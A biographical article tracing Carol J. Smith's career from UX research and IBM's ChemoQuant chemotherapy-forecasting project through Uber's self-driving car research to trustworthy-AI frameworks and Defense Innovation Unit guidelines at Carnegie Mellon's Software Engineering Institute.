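# Carol J. Smith: a career from user-experience research to the AI Division of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

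## User research in industry and at IBM Watson, 2001 to 2017

Carol J. Smith is a user-experience researcher at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh funded mostly by the US Department of Defense. She leads the AI Division's Trust Lab, which studies how to build and assess trustworthy AI. Her title is principal research scientist in human-machine interaction, according to an undated profile on the website of the software engineering conference ICSE 2021. Her earlier jobs included a design post at IBM Watson and research on Uber's self-driving cars.

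User experience (UX) research is the study of how people use a product, through interviews, observation and tests, to guide its design. In the best-known method, the usability test, a researcher asks someone to carry out a set task, such as paying a bill on a bank's website, then watches without helping and records where the person fails. Interviews and observation can start earlier, before there is anything to test. Researchers use them to find out who the users are, what their work involves and what they need to know while doing it.

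In *What Can Carol Smith's Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us* (O'Neill, 2020), an interview for O'Neill's podcast on data and design, Smith brought up the Bloomberg Terminal, a screen crammed with market data. It looks like a mess to outsiders, but financial analysts find it enormously helpful. A designer who tidied it up to please outsiders would probably ruin it for the analysts. Smith thought designers could find the right amount of information only by working with the people concerned and learning their jobs in depth, and that the right amount differs from person to person even on one system. A technician tracing a fault, for example, needs different information from someone who just uses the machine.

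She also told O'Neill that the people she studied had always given their consent, knew what she was doing and why, and could stop at any time. She counts this practice as the start of her interest in ethics, well before she worked on AI.

Smith's example from Goodyear, the tyre company, illustrates human-machine teaming, which means the division of work, information and control between a person and an automated system. She worked there on giant mining vehicles with tyres 15 feet high and operators seated about 30 feet up. She wanted to know how the operators managed these machines and understood what was going on. An operator at that height can't lean out to check a tyre and has to rely on instruments, the feel of the vehicle or a colleague on the ground. Somebody also has to decide which warnings the operator sees and who may stop the truck. Smith did not tell O'Neill how much of the work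 the vehicles did automatically, so this is only a simple example of teaming. The account rests on her recollection alone, and she gave neither dates nor a job title.

The rest of the early record is also sparse. Her career seems to have begun around 2001, a year inferred from the years of experience given in later sources. RSA Conference's undated speaker biography, *Carol Smith*, lists 18 years of UX research and a position at the SEI, which she joined in 2019. O'Neill's notes of December 2020 give 20 years, probably a round number. An undated biography in the UXPA Journal also gives 18 years, but in nearly the same words as RSA Conference's, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Smith most likely wrote the text behind both.

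Her degree is better attested, in that every biography of any length mentions it. She holds a master's from DePaul University in Chicago in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. The earliest dated mention is in the Society for Technical Communication's *Carol Smith*, a speaker page for an introductory UX talk on 9 December 2015. According to the page, she had led projects for government, non-profit and private clients in education, finance, health care, insurance, manufacturing and retail. That range suggests consultancy work, and Goodyear would fit under manufacturing, but the page lists no employer before IBM. The sources for roughly the first fourteen years therefore provide only a list of industries and one company that she mentioned in passing.

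Her voluntary work is better documented. She served two terms on the international board of the User Experience Professionals Association (UXPA), the field's professional body, though the biographies don't give the years. By her early years at the SEI she was also an editor of the UXPA's *Journal of Usability Studies*. RSA Conference credits her with more than 130 talks and workshops in 40 cities. She has also co-chaired a conference for information architects, who organise the content of websites and other systems, according to the IA Conference's undated *carol smith*.

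By the December 2015 talk, Smith was Watson Design Team Manager at IBM in Pittsburgh. Watson began as a question-answering system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then used the name for a range of AI products for businesses. Several of Smith's later biographies date her work on AI from 2015, so Watson may have been her introduction to the field. There is no record of how many people she managed or which products they worked on.

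Software teams commonly worked in short cycles, often of two weeks, and planned each one as they finished the last. A study that took two months would end too late to inform what the programmers were building. The usual remedy was to run small studies often, show people rough sketches instead of finished screens, and stay a cycle or so ahead of the programmers. Smith's habits suit this approach. She told O'Neill that she is not a visual designer and that she makes wireframes (bare outlines of a screen) and prototypes, mostly to try out early ideas and catch early problems, then works with someone who can develop them further. She was describing her practice in 2020, not the Pittsburgh team's.

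### ChemoQuant

The fullest example of her work at IBM is a charity project. IBM Health Corps lent teams of IBM staff free of charge to public health organisations. In 2016 IBM picked five projects from more than 100 applications and valued its total help at $2.5 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *IBM names health orgs that will receive pro bono guidance*. One was for the American Cancer Society, which wanted a tool to forecast how much chemotherapy countries in sub-Saharan Africa would need. The intended users included the health ministries of Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda (Taft, *IBM's First Health Corps Grant Recipients at a Glance*, September 2016).

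Fewer than one in ten cancer patients in the region got any treatment, even simple pain relief, although the most common cancers there are treatable. In Scientific American's *Helping Cancer's Forgotten Victims*, Sally Cowal of the American Cancer Society and Jen Crozier of IBM partly blamed the way countries bought drugs. Health ministries could not systematically predict patient numbers, and their orders were too small to bring affordable prices. The suppliers willing to serve them held small stocks and charged high prices, which varied wildly even between neighbouring countries. Shortages also contributed to a trade in counterfeit cancer drugs, according to Mangan and Dawe (2018) in *ChemoQuant*, a blog post on the project.

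All four of these writers described a problem that their own organisations or partners were offering to solve. Martei, Chiyapo and colleagues, outside researchers in Philadelphia, Boston and Botswana, also found in *Methodology to Forecast Volume and Cost of Cancer Drugs* (2018) that hospitals in poorer countries often run out of cancer drugs, and warned that these shortages can kill patients.

Rich countries more or less order the drugs their hospitals used the year before, drawing on years of purchasing data. African ministries had little such data. Past use is also a bad guide where drugs keep running out, because it reflects what hospitals could get rather than what patients needed. Cancer makes ordering harder because it is many diseases, each treated with its own combination of drugs. One drug may serve several cancers, and the choice of drugs depends on how far the disease has advanced.

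IBM's guide for the programme's 2018 applicants describes teams of five or six specialists who lived and worked at the host's location for three weeks. They might gather data, run workshops with the people involved and build prototypes. The host organisation received expertise but no money, and had to find its own funds to continue the work. Smith's slides on the ChemoQuant project match this description. A team of six lived together for three weeks, mapped the logic that the cancer experts used, and made prototypes.

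The evidence for her part in the tool comes from those slides. IBM's guide and Mangan and Dawe's post do not list the team's members. *ChemoQuant*, an undated medical-conference abstract on the tool by five IBM employees (Eggebraaten, Urman and colleagues), does not name her. Her absence there is weak evidence that she was not involved, since the three-week design team and the people who wrote the abstract may have been different. But nobody else's account shows which parts of the tool were hers.

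What the experts' logic had to cover is easier to see from the finished tool, which Mangan and Dawe describe step by step:

1. The user forecasts how many cancer patients a region will treat in a given period, from past data and projections.
2. The tool divides them by type of cancer and by characteristics such as stage. It draws on Globocan (a global database of cancer cases), local cancer registries where they exist, and published studies.
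3. It matches each group of patients to a course of treatment, using guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, along with local ones.
4. It adds up how many patients will need each drug, converts that into packs or vials, and estimates the cost from suppliers' prices.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a country expects to treat 10,000 patients, and 20 per cent of them, or 2,000, have breast cancer. If a quarter of those have a form of the disease that calls for a certain drug, 500 people need it, and at twelve vials each the ministry should order 6,000 vials. A local oncologist might object that patients in her country reach hospital late, and that the true share is a third rather than a quarter. The order would then rise by a third, to 8,000 vials. Because one assumption can change the total this much, it matters that ChemoQuant's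 users could adjust the figures at each step to fit local patients and practice.

From this description, ChemoQuant looks like a chain of multiplications that a health official can follow and correct. Nothing described requires machine learning, although Cowal and Crozier connected Health Corps with IBM's experience of using Watson in cancer care. The approach wasn't unique to IBM. In the same month as Mangan and Dawe's post, Martei and colleagues published a method that also started from the number of expected cases and worked through standard treatment plans, in their case using guidance attached to the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines. ChemoQuant is therefore better evidence of Smith's work with experts and prototypes than of her work on AI.

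The tool's later history is only partly clear. At the end of the three weeks the team had what IBM called "the foundation of a functional, user-friendly tool", not a finished product. Cowal and Crozier wrote that it would be free and that the Ugandan and Ethiopian ministries would start using it the following month. Their essay is undated but probably predates June 2017, because they were still hoping for cheaper drug deals when they wrote it. By February 2018 Mangan and Dawe, one of whom worked for IBM, described ChemoQuant as developed and deployed. They did not say how many ministries used it or compare its forecasts with what hospitals later needed.

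In June 2017 the American Cancer Society and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that works with governments and drug makers, reached agreements with Pfizer and Cipla that made 16 cancer medicines cheaper in six countries, which together had an estimated 44 per cent of the region's cancer cases. Mangan and Dawe present the agreements as an addition to the forecasting work, which was supposed to lead to bigger orders and lower prices, and do not claim that one produced the other. The two charities had also been working together since 2015, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Cancer*, before the Health Corps team existed. Their partnership has since grown to 26 treatments in 30 countries.

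After 2018, the partners no longer mentioned the forecasting tool ChemoQuant in their own news. IBM went on to build other tools with the American Cancer Society. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *CHAI and partners establish new alliance to help fight cancer* (2019) describes an online guide to treatment options for African oncologists and an app for checking that clinics handle chemotherapy safely, but does not mention ChemoQuant.

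There is one possible later use of ChemoQuant, in Zambia. The country used to estimate its needs from past consumption, but it was about to open two new cancer centres and expected more cases, so it switched to a forecast based on the burden of disease. Dr Susan Citonje Msadabwe of the Cancer Diseases Hospital in Lusaka explained the change in ecancer's *The quantification of cancer medicines in Zambia* (2024). The planners used tools from the American Cancer Society and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines, and estimated a need of about $10.7 million. The ministry used the result for its 2022 to 2026 budgets. It received only about $4 million to buy the medicines, but Msadabwe said that showing the shortfall for the first time had helped to bring in more money for later years. The method and guidelines are the same as ChemoQuant's, but she did not name the software, and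 the society may have built another tool by then.

### Explaining AI to designers, 2017

In 2017 Smith also gave talks explaining AI to other designers. In her slides she told them that the "singularity", the supposed point when machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, was still far off. Her slides are a poor guide to how fast the field would move. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and general-purpose AI models now write software and work through long tasks on their own.

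Her practical advice to designers has lasted better, at least as she gave it to O'Neill in 2020. She said the old rules of clear design still apply to AI, and apply more strongly because the systems are more complicated. The hard part for someone who has mostly made websites is that an AI system's data can change quickly, and the way people interact with it has to change too. By then she had left IBM, in 2017, to work on Uber's self-driving cars, an especially demanding case.

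## Research on Uber's self-driving cars, 2017 to 2019

Smith worked at Uber for roughly two years. She told O'Neill that she joined in 2017. This was probably late in the year, because her slides for a talk on 23 September still carry IBM Watson's name, although speakers can be slow to change a slide template. It is less clear when she left. Her biography for the UXPA's 2019 conference says she was leading UX research on the self-driving car experience in Pittsburgh, and UXPA's *Topics in Ethics Roundtable* (2019) dates her session to 25 June. But speakers often send in their biographies months ahead, and this one gives her job title as "Consultant", which is odd for someone on Uber's staff. By early 2020, her RSA Conference biography listed the SEI as her employer.

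Her seniority is also a little unclear. According to the conference biography, she led the research, while O'Neill introduced her as a former senior researcher. Both could be true, since senior researchers often lead studies without managing anyone.

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the company's research arm for self-driving cars, tested the cars on public roads in Pittsburgh and Arizona with a trained operator in each one, according to an undated Carnegie Mellon University profile of Emily Duff Bartel, an ATG product manager. Uber sold the group to Aurora, another self-driving company, in a deal announced in December 2020.

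### Passengers, operators and developers

Smith told O'Neill that she studied three groups of people at Uber: possible passengers, the operators in the test cars, and the developers who built the system. She described the questions she was working on but none of the results, so there is no way to tell how much her research changed the cars.

Smith wanted to know what passengers would expect from a self-driving car and how it could earn their trust. According to the Carnegie Mellon profile, Uber had mounted a tablet-sized screen between the front seats, and its researchers were trying to work out what to put on it. Someone in the back might want a reminder to buckle up, or a sign that the car had detected people crossing the street and would slow down. They might want both, or find both too much. Duff Bartel had worked on these screens for the launch of Uber's pilots in Pittsburgh and Tempe,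 according to SXSW's *Emily Duff Bartel*, and she was one of a handful of people doing user research there. Smith very likely worked on the same problem, but neither page mentions her.

Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a Google project, faced the same problem. Its researchers noticed that passengers and human drivers communicate constantly, often without speaking, and that this communication is missing in a car with no driver. Waymo responded by showing passengers a simplified 3D picture of the surroundings on screens in the front and back. The Institute of Design's *How Design Can Build Trust and Transform Our Relationship with Autonomous Technology* (2025), a summary of a talk by Waymo's head of user experience, Ryan Powell, reports that passengers tended to get anxious around roadworks and that it helped to show them the traffic cones the car had detected. This is a company's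 account of its own product, and the summary gives no measurements. Passengers can also be reassured without being safe, because the picture shows that the car has detected the cones but not that it will steer around them correctly.

The operators needed information more urgently. Smith studied how they could tell what the car was about to do and what they needed to do, which made this a much clearer case of human-machine teaming than the mining vehicles at Goodyear. Suppose a test car slows down behind a parked delivery van. It may be about to pass, or it may be waiting because the software has mistaken the van for a car in a queue. An operator who can't tell which will take over either too early, spoiling the test, or too late. Showing the car's planned path would help prevent early takeovers. Preventing late ones also requires a warning that the operator will notice and understand at once.

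Smith also discussed warnings in ordinary cars with Royal-Lawson and Axbom in *Building trust in AI*, an episode of their design podcast. The transcript is undated, but they recorded it at UXLx, a conference held every May in Lisbon, whose website lists her as a speaker for 2023. Royal-Lawson said that his car, which could keep itself in lane, beeped at various points and he didn't really know what the beeps meant. Smith said that a driver playing loud music might not hear them. She also complained that the cars she had seen made urgent warnings about as prominent as a notice that the washer fluid was low. Royal-Lawson added that drivers have to respond correctly to some warnings the first time, so they never get a chance to learn what those warnings mean.

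The developers needed to read the data that the cars produced. Smith aimed to give them an easily understood overview without losing the complexity underneath. This is difficult because a self-driving car works in stages. Its software typically combines readings from cameras and other sensors, labels the objects around it, predicts how they will move, and then plans a path. A developer who wants to know why a car braked hard has to find the stage that went wrong, which a display that only reported "obstacle ahead" would not show. The sensors may have missed a cyclist, or the software may have detected her but wrongly predicted that she would turn.

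In 2020, Smith thought designers had barely started working on displays for experts like these. Consumer displays, including Tesla's, by contrast showed little more than speed and direction.

### Passing with a centimetre to spare

Overtaking is Smith's best example of how what is technically safe can differ from what feels safe to passengers. Human drivers like to leave a few feet (she guessed three to five) between themselves and the car they are passing. A self-driving car could pass with a centimetre to spare and still be technically safe because it hasn't hit anything, but she doubted that many passengers would feel safe. She had been in countries where drivers pass each other about that closely, and it felt very risky even at lower speeds.

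The example captures how passengers feel, but calling a one-centimetre gap "technically safe" overstates its safety. A centimetre is enough only if both cars hold their course perfectly. If the other car drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it closes that gap in a fiftieth of a second, too quickly for any driver or computer to do much about it. Closing a one-metre gap would take two seconds. The distance people want is therefore partly a sensible allowance for other people's mistakes.

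O'Neill suggested that engineers might be able to use the vehicle's size and speed to work out a comfortable distance, and asked whether Smith's job was to turn such feelings into requirements for the system. Smith said that it was to some extent, though she had done more of it in the past. She doubted whether one number could suit everybody, because aggressive and cautious drivers mean different things by "safe". A car might adjust to each of them, or they might need separate systems, and she didn't know what should happen when they share a ride.

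A formula could still set a minimum distance for everyone and let passengers ask for more. That would deal with much of the variation, though not with the shared ride. It also leaves out everyone else on the road, and people stuck behind the car may want it to be less timid than its passenger does. Waymo found in San Francisco that its cars also had to be somewhat assertive to keep up with dense traffic. At a four-way stop, they now edge forward slightly to show other drivers and pedestrians that they are ready to go.

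In the same interview Smith played down the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway tram will kill people whichever track it takes. Discussions of self-driving cars often use it to ask whom a car should hit. She objected that it concerns a decision in the moment, whereas designers work long before any accident. They can ask where the trolley should stop so that it reaches neither group, and who needs to know that it has stopped. She was talking mainly about military vehicles by then, and admitted that an automatic stop can create risks of its own. For example, a sensor fault could make a car halt in a fast lane. Designers can't prevent every dilemma, but most of their practical choices are about prevention.

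### Talks on autonomous vehicles, 2018 and 2019

While at Uber, Smith gave talks about autonomous vehicles to other designers. She asked for transparency about the data behind these systems and how developers had trained them. This information would be more useful to a city deciding whether to allow a service than to a passenger. For instance, city officials in Pittsburgh would need to know before winter if a company had trained its cars mostly on dry, wide roads in Arizona.

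She also wanted researchers to study a wide range of riders, and talked about vulnerable people in particular. People who volunteer to try a self-driving car are likely to be keener on the technology than most, and less likely to be frail or need help getting in. A taxi driver can help a passenger to the door or notice that someone has fallen ill, and a service without drivers needs another way to do both. Researchers who studied only healthy enthusiasts would not learn about these needs.

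Motion sickness was another of her topics. Drivers rarely get carsick, and the usual explanation is that they know which way the car is about to move. In a self-driving car everyone is a passenger, and many will be looking down at a phone or a book, since the free time is one of the main attractions. That tends to make the sickness worse. A screen that shows the route might help passengers prepare for a turn, or it might only give them another thing to look down at. Researchers would have to test it with people in a moving car rather than with a sketch on paper.

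She expected slow, shared rides on private land in the near future. These were a good place to start because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a shuttle at 15 miles an hour needs about a ninth of the distance that a car needs at 45. The owner of a campus or business park can also fix the route and keep other traffic off it.

Towards the end of her time at Uber, Smith spoke about a broader range of subjects. The UXPA session in June 2019 was an hour-long discussion of ethics in design. Its programme did not single out cars, and covered racist Twitter bots, voice systems that impersonate humans, and the ethics of remote user studies.

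### Her forecasts and the cars on the road

Smith told O'Neill that she had been "somewhat ignorant" about the status of self-driving technology when she took the job. Uber's cars were driving around her neighbourhood, apparently by themselves, and seemed to be improving fast, so she assumed that self-driving cars would arrive soon. She hoped her children could use them instead of learning to drive. By December 2020 she had concluded that this would not happen.

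Someone watching a self-driving car from the pavement can see it take a corner, but not how often the operator has to step in or how the car handles rare events, which matter most for safety. Americans drive something like 3 trillion miles a year, Powell said in the Institute of Design's *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo*. With around 40,000 road deaths a year, that is about one death for every 75 million miles. A small test fleet could look excellent for months, and there would still be almost no evidence of whether it was safer than human drivers.

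In 2023 Smith told Royal-Lawson and Axbom that even the vehicles sold as self-driving only combined driver aids such as lane-keeping, automatic braking and cruise control, and that nobody should trust them to drive. She was worried about people who did, such as drivers who felt unsafe in snow and switched these systems on because they thought the car would cope better than they could. Axbom, by contrast, didn't dare use his cruise control in heavy rain or snow because he was afraid it would brake for no reason. In both cases the driver had no good way to find out the system's limits.

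Smith was right about nearly all the cars that people could buy in 2023. The main exception was a system Mercedes had begun selling in Germany in 2022, which let drivers take their eyes off the road in slow motorway traffic. But her claim covered all "the vehicles out there", which was too sweeping because Waymo was already carrying passengers around Phoenix with nobody at the wheel.

Driverless taxi services have grown a great deal since. The Institute of Design put Waymo at 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, and the number has probably gone up since then. Uber, which had sold its own self-driving group, began offering rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Waymo's rivals include Tesla, whose two-seat Cybercab is designed to work without a driver. An undated podcast listing, Stanford CIS's *Bryant Walker Smith examines the state of the self-driving industry*,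 mentions the Cybercab's rollout but gives no figures.

Her forecast of slow shared rides on private land now looks too cautious. Waymo's cars run on public streets in ordinary city traffic, and each customer hails one much as they would an Uber. Her forecast may have been reasonable for the next year or two, but it was a poor guide to where driverless cars would first carry large numbers of people.

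The remark about her children has proved more accurate. Waymo operates only in certain cities, and most American teenagers still live in places where they need to drive to get around.

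## The move to the Software Engineering Institute, 2019 to 2022

Smith most likely joined the SEI in the summer or early autumn of 2019. In June the UXPA was still advertising her as the leader of UX research on Uber's self-driving cars. On 8 October she published a paper on trustworthy AI, particularly for government systems, the kind of work she went on to do at the institute. Neither she nor the SEI seems to have given an exact starting date.

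The SEI is a federally funded research and development centre. Carnegie Mellon runs it under a contract with the Air Force, and an agreement with the Department of Defense sets its mission, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Work with Us*. The department set it up in 1984 to make buying and building software more of an engineering discipline. A five-year contract extension in 2020 was worth up to $2.7 billion, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*, and the department renewed the contract for another five years in 2025.

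Federal rules reserve such centres for long-term research that neither civil servants nor ordinary contractors could do as well. Because the centres often see sensitive government and company information, the rules also bar them from using it to compete with private firms. So a centre typically tries out an idea and leaves a company or a military office to build the finished system. Smith told O'Neill that this was why she mostly worked on prototypes. Her work was "super early", and much of it was thinking ideas through.

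Her first unit there was the Emerging Technology Center. RSA Conference's biography in early 2020 and the Software Engineering Institute's (2020) notes for a podcast that April both listed her in it. On 1 July 2021 the SEI announced a new AI Division under Matthew Gaston, then head of the Emerging Technology Center. The division would draw on the centre's work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021), but the announcement did not describe the division as the centre under a new name.

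Smith seems to have kept the same job when she moved from the old centre to the AI Division. *Navigating the Complexity of Trust* (Smith, 2021) still gave the old centre's Twitter handle in November 2021, and the Software Engineering Institute (2022) listed her in the AI Division on 11 January 2022. Both sources describe her as a senior research scientist.

About a year after the move, she told O'Neill that she had taken the job to help "keep our warfighters safe". Many soldiers who use AI have no background in computer science, and she wanted to help them understand what a system was doing and keep proper control of it. This resembles her work with the operators of Uber's test cars, except that soldiers have less choice about their equipment and may have to use it under fire.

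### The 2019 framework

In *Designing Trustworthy AI* (2019), Smith proposed a framework for teams that build AI systems. She wrote that people in the field talked a great deal about ethics and trust but had few frameworks to guide them in practice. She thought that trustworthy systems needed diverse teams, and that such teams needed to agree on a set of ethics.

In *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*, Smith (2022) recommended the Montréal Declaration to designers. Its ten principles for AI include well-being, privacy, equity and prudence. In her view, adopting such a list gives team members explicit permission to question a project's wider effects. An engineer who is uneasy about a feature can then appeal to principles the team has already agreed on.

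One of the four principles in her own framework, "accountable to humans," requires people to keep ultimate control and make the final decisions about anyone's life, health, quality of life or reputation. In the 2022 slides she added that the system's significant decisions must come with an explanation, and that people must be able to override, appeal and reverse them. This is a little hard to reconcile with the first requirement, because a system that never makes the final decision shouldn't need an appeals process. The two are compatible if the system acts provisionally, as when a bank's software freezes an account until an employee reviews it. But appeal and reversal don't work for actions that nobody can undo, such as firing a weapon, so a person has to make those decisions beforehand.

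"Cognizant of speculative risks and benefits" means working out in advance how a system could do harm as well as good, including through deliberate misuse. The team should then plan its response, including who can report a problem and to whom, who can turn the system off, and who needs to know that it is off.

The third principle, "respectful and secure", is mostly about data. Smith told O'Neill that a team should collect no more than it needs and take responsibility for everything it collects. Security also has to be easy enough to use, or people will write their passwords on sticky notes.

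To be "honest and usable", a system has to identify itself as AI and make clear its limitations, who built it and where its data came from. Smith gave the example, from a talk she had attended, of an organisation that found its AI system was significantly biased when it assessed certain candidates. Its staff stopped using the system for those candidates but kept using it for the others because it was faster. They could do this only because they knew in advance whom the system would treat unfairly, and it still left those candidates with a slower process.

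The accompanying checklist turns the principles into questions for a team to discuss, such as when control should pass from the person to the machine and back. Smith described it as a way to bridge the gap between "do no harm" and reality. It does not produce a score, and a team can complete it with poor answers.

She demonstrated the questions on an imaginary app, SmartPackage, which tracks online orders and photographs parcels when they arrive. She asked whether the app or the customer should decide when to send an alert, and who can see the pictures and the address. A photograph of a parcel on a doorstep is useful to the customer, but anyone else who sees it can learn that there is something to steal.

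O'Neill suggested a quick first check of each project, so that a tool for handling internal paperwork could go ahead without a long review, and Smith thought that was reasonable. She wanted far more care with systems that affect the public or have a history of unfairness, such as those for mortgage lending. Bias in past lending data carries over into a system trained on it, and she called the idea that AI would remove that bias "nonsense".

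### Abusability testing

Smith's main technique for finding risks was abusability testing, which she credited the designer Dan Brown with popularizing. Unlike a usability test, it doesn't require anyone to use the system. The team describes what the system is for and who benefits, then imagines the worst that could happen. An attacker might break into it, somebody might switch it off by accident, or a user might turn it against another person. Smith also recommended a variant in which the team invents a plot for *Black Mirror*, the British television series about technology going wrong.

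Her example was a home with a smart thermostat and smart speakers. Couples tend to share passwords, so a partner who becomes violent and then leaves may still have access to the devices. He can make his former partner's life unbearable from anywhere by making the house uncomfortably hot or cold or turning up the speakers.

An ordinary security test could easily miss this, because the ex-partner has a valid password and the devices are working as intended. The designers wrongly assumed that everyone with the password would always be welcome.

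If the remedy were a thermostat button that removes everybody else's access, an abuser who still lives in the house could press it first and lock out the victim. A message telling the abuser that he has lost access might also provoke him. A safer design might let anyone in the house adjust the temperature by hand, regardless of the app's settings, and let the victim see who else is connected without alerting them. It would help to ask a domestic abuse charity before choosing a design.

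Smith used the example to explain why a team's life experience matters. Someone who has been stalked, she said, will think of many more ways to abuse a system than someone who has never felt unsafe. She hoped people worked in organisations where they felt safe enough to say so. Her argument is persuasive, although it burdens colleagues who may not want to discuss their past at work. In a lighter example, O'Neill wondered what his years as a touring musician could contribute to military design, and she pointed out that he knew about cramming people and equipment into a vehicle that was too small.

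The method's weakness is that it identifies possible dangers without estimating how likely they are. An imaginative team will think of more dangers than it can fix, and has to choose among them some other way.

### The objections in the 2020 interview

O'Neill suggested to Smith that business leaders see ethics as a tax on their projects. She conceded that ethics was a hard sell and said many of them would probably not understand until there were lawsuits. But she thought the time for moving fast and breaking things was over, and that taking three weeks instead of two was a win if it protected people. She also compared ethics to accessibility for disabled users, which is hard to add once a system is finished.

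The comparison with accessibility is her better argument, because it means that some of the time is not really extra. Her figures are less reassuring, since a team that took three weeks over every two-week cycle would complete about 17 cycles a year instead of 26, which few managers would accept. She probably meant an occasional extra week. She also admitted that she didn't face this pressure in her work on prototypes, though she had in earlier jobs.

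He also asked what use a code of ethics was against an enemy who would ignore it, and whether the US wouldn't bend its own rules to keep up, automating one thing after another until machines were fighting machines. Smith replied that the armed forces had always faced opponents who would go to any lengths to win, and that the United States she believed in did not want to present itself that way. She acknowledged that the balance was difficult, especially in cybersecurity, where some of her colleagues had to consider setting traps for attackers.

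That is a statement of values, and it doesn't address the military disadvantages. Much of her framework creates little disadvantage or even an advantage, because soldiers fight better with equipment whose limits they understand. Human control is different because, against a swarm of drones, a side that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't.

O'Neill's last objection was that Smith's concern for human life seemed at odds with warfare, since an offensive weapon is meant to harm people. Smith said that the Department of Defense had always had standards of conduct for soldiers, which they mostly followed, and that AI systems should meet them too. She added that no soldier wants to be responsible for killing someone they didn't intend to injure. Her principle therefore protects bystanders and friendly troops but does little for the people a soldier intends to kill,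 whose protection depends on the laws of war.

Smith insisted that responsibility for such decisions stays with the individual soldier, as it always has. "It's just a computer," she said of an AI system, and a computer has no rights or responsibilities. On this view, no one can excuse a decision by blaming the machine. But if a system labels a farm truck as a missile launcher and gives a soldier four seconds to approve a strike, most of the fault lies with whoever built the system or deployed it with so little time for checking, even though the soldier made the decision. Smith's view is fair only when soldiers have the understanding and control that she joined the SEI to give them.

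### The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines

Nobody seems to have tested Smith's framework by comparing teams that used it with teams that didn't. The closest thing to a trial involved related guidelines that she helped write for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military.

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They gave contractors very little practical direction. DIU began working on practical guidance in March 2020 and published it in November 2021 as a set of worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system. DIU staff drafted the guidelines with SEI researchers, according to a text by Smith and DIU's Jared Dunnmon in Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*. Smith and her SEI colleague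 Alexandrea Van Deusen were two of the five authors, but there is no account of which parts she wrote.

Smith and Dunnmon wrote that the work had already sped up projects by clarifying goals and roles at the start, but they gave no figures. Critics complained that DIU had said nothing about autonomous weapons. Their co-author Bryce Goodman answered that the guidelines were not a cure-all and might not apply to projects with no route to responsible deployment, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021).

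Eleven companies tried out the guidelines in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that some companies gave answers too short to assess, and that one was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias until DIU promised to keep the details confidential. A worksheet took very roughly two to six hours at each stage, much less than Smith's extra week. But DIU also supplied its own technical and ethics specialists, and still found the demand on staff considerable.

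DIU noticed that companies with a good grasp of responsible AI tended to do better work overall, though this may only mean that competent companies are good at both. DIU counted the process as a success if a company had revealed and documented problems, even if it had not solved them. The most serious gap came after deployment, when the military often lacked the people or tools to monitor a system and relied on the company to monitor itself. DIU made these assessments of its own programme without a comparison group.

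After the trial, the Department of Defense built its wider Responsible AI Toolkit partly on the guidelines, according to its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. The guidelines were never law, but a contract could require a company to follow them.

The status of DIU's guidelines in 2026 is uncertain. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is nearly the opposite of Smith's case for slower work. Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He did not mention DIU's guidelines, but the board could presumably waive them.

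Hegseth left out the ethical principles but did not explicitly drop the long-standing preference for human control, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out. Congress had also just told the department to write a framework for assessing AI models, including principles for ethical use, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026).

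In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, still described responsible AI as the department's approach to safety. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommended clearer roles and action on staffing to carry it out. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged projects did not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. So nobody appears to have withdrawn the guidelines Smith worked on, but a project team in a hurry now has more ways to avoid following them.

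### Teaching and research at Carnegie Mellon

Smith has also taught at the university's Human-Computer Interaction Institute (HCII) since at least early 2020, when RSA Conference listed her as an adjunct instructor. She used the same title in her slides from November 2021 and January 2022. According to UXLx's 2023 biography, she taught graduate and undergraduate courses. None of these sources lists the courses or the terms in which she taught, so it is unclear how much she taught.

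She also had a role in the responsible AI group at the Block Center, which studies how technology affects society. An undated Carnegie Mellon page lists her under "Advisory Council and Interim Leadership", alongside the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Alex John London. The page gives her unit as the AI Division, so it dates from July 2021 or later.

Her best-documented work with the HCII is a small study of hazard analysis, the practice of working out how a system could fail before it does. In fault tree analysis, one of several formal methods, engineers start with an accident, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and trace back every combination of faults that could cause it. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked whether people who build AI use such methods, and what might suit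 them better.

They approached 37 people through personal contacts and referrals, and interviewed eight of them for half an hour each. The eight included a safety lead at a self-driving car company, a start-up founder and a professor who taught software engineering for AI. The researchers had expected more people to accept, and suspected that many were wary because admitting knowledge of a risk can create legal liability. Two asked to see the questions in advance.

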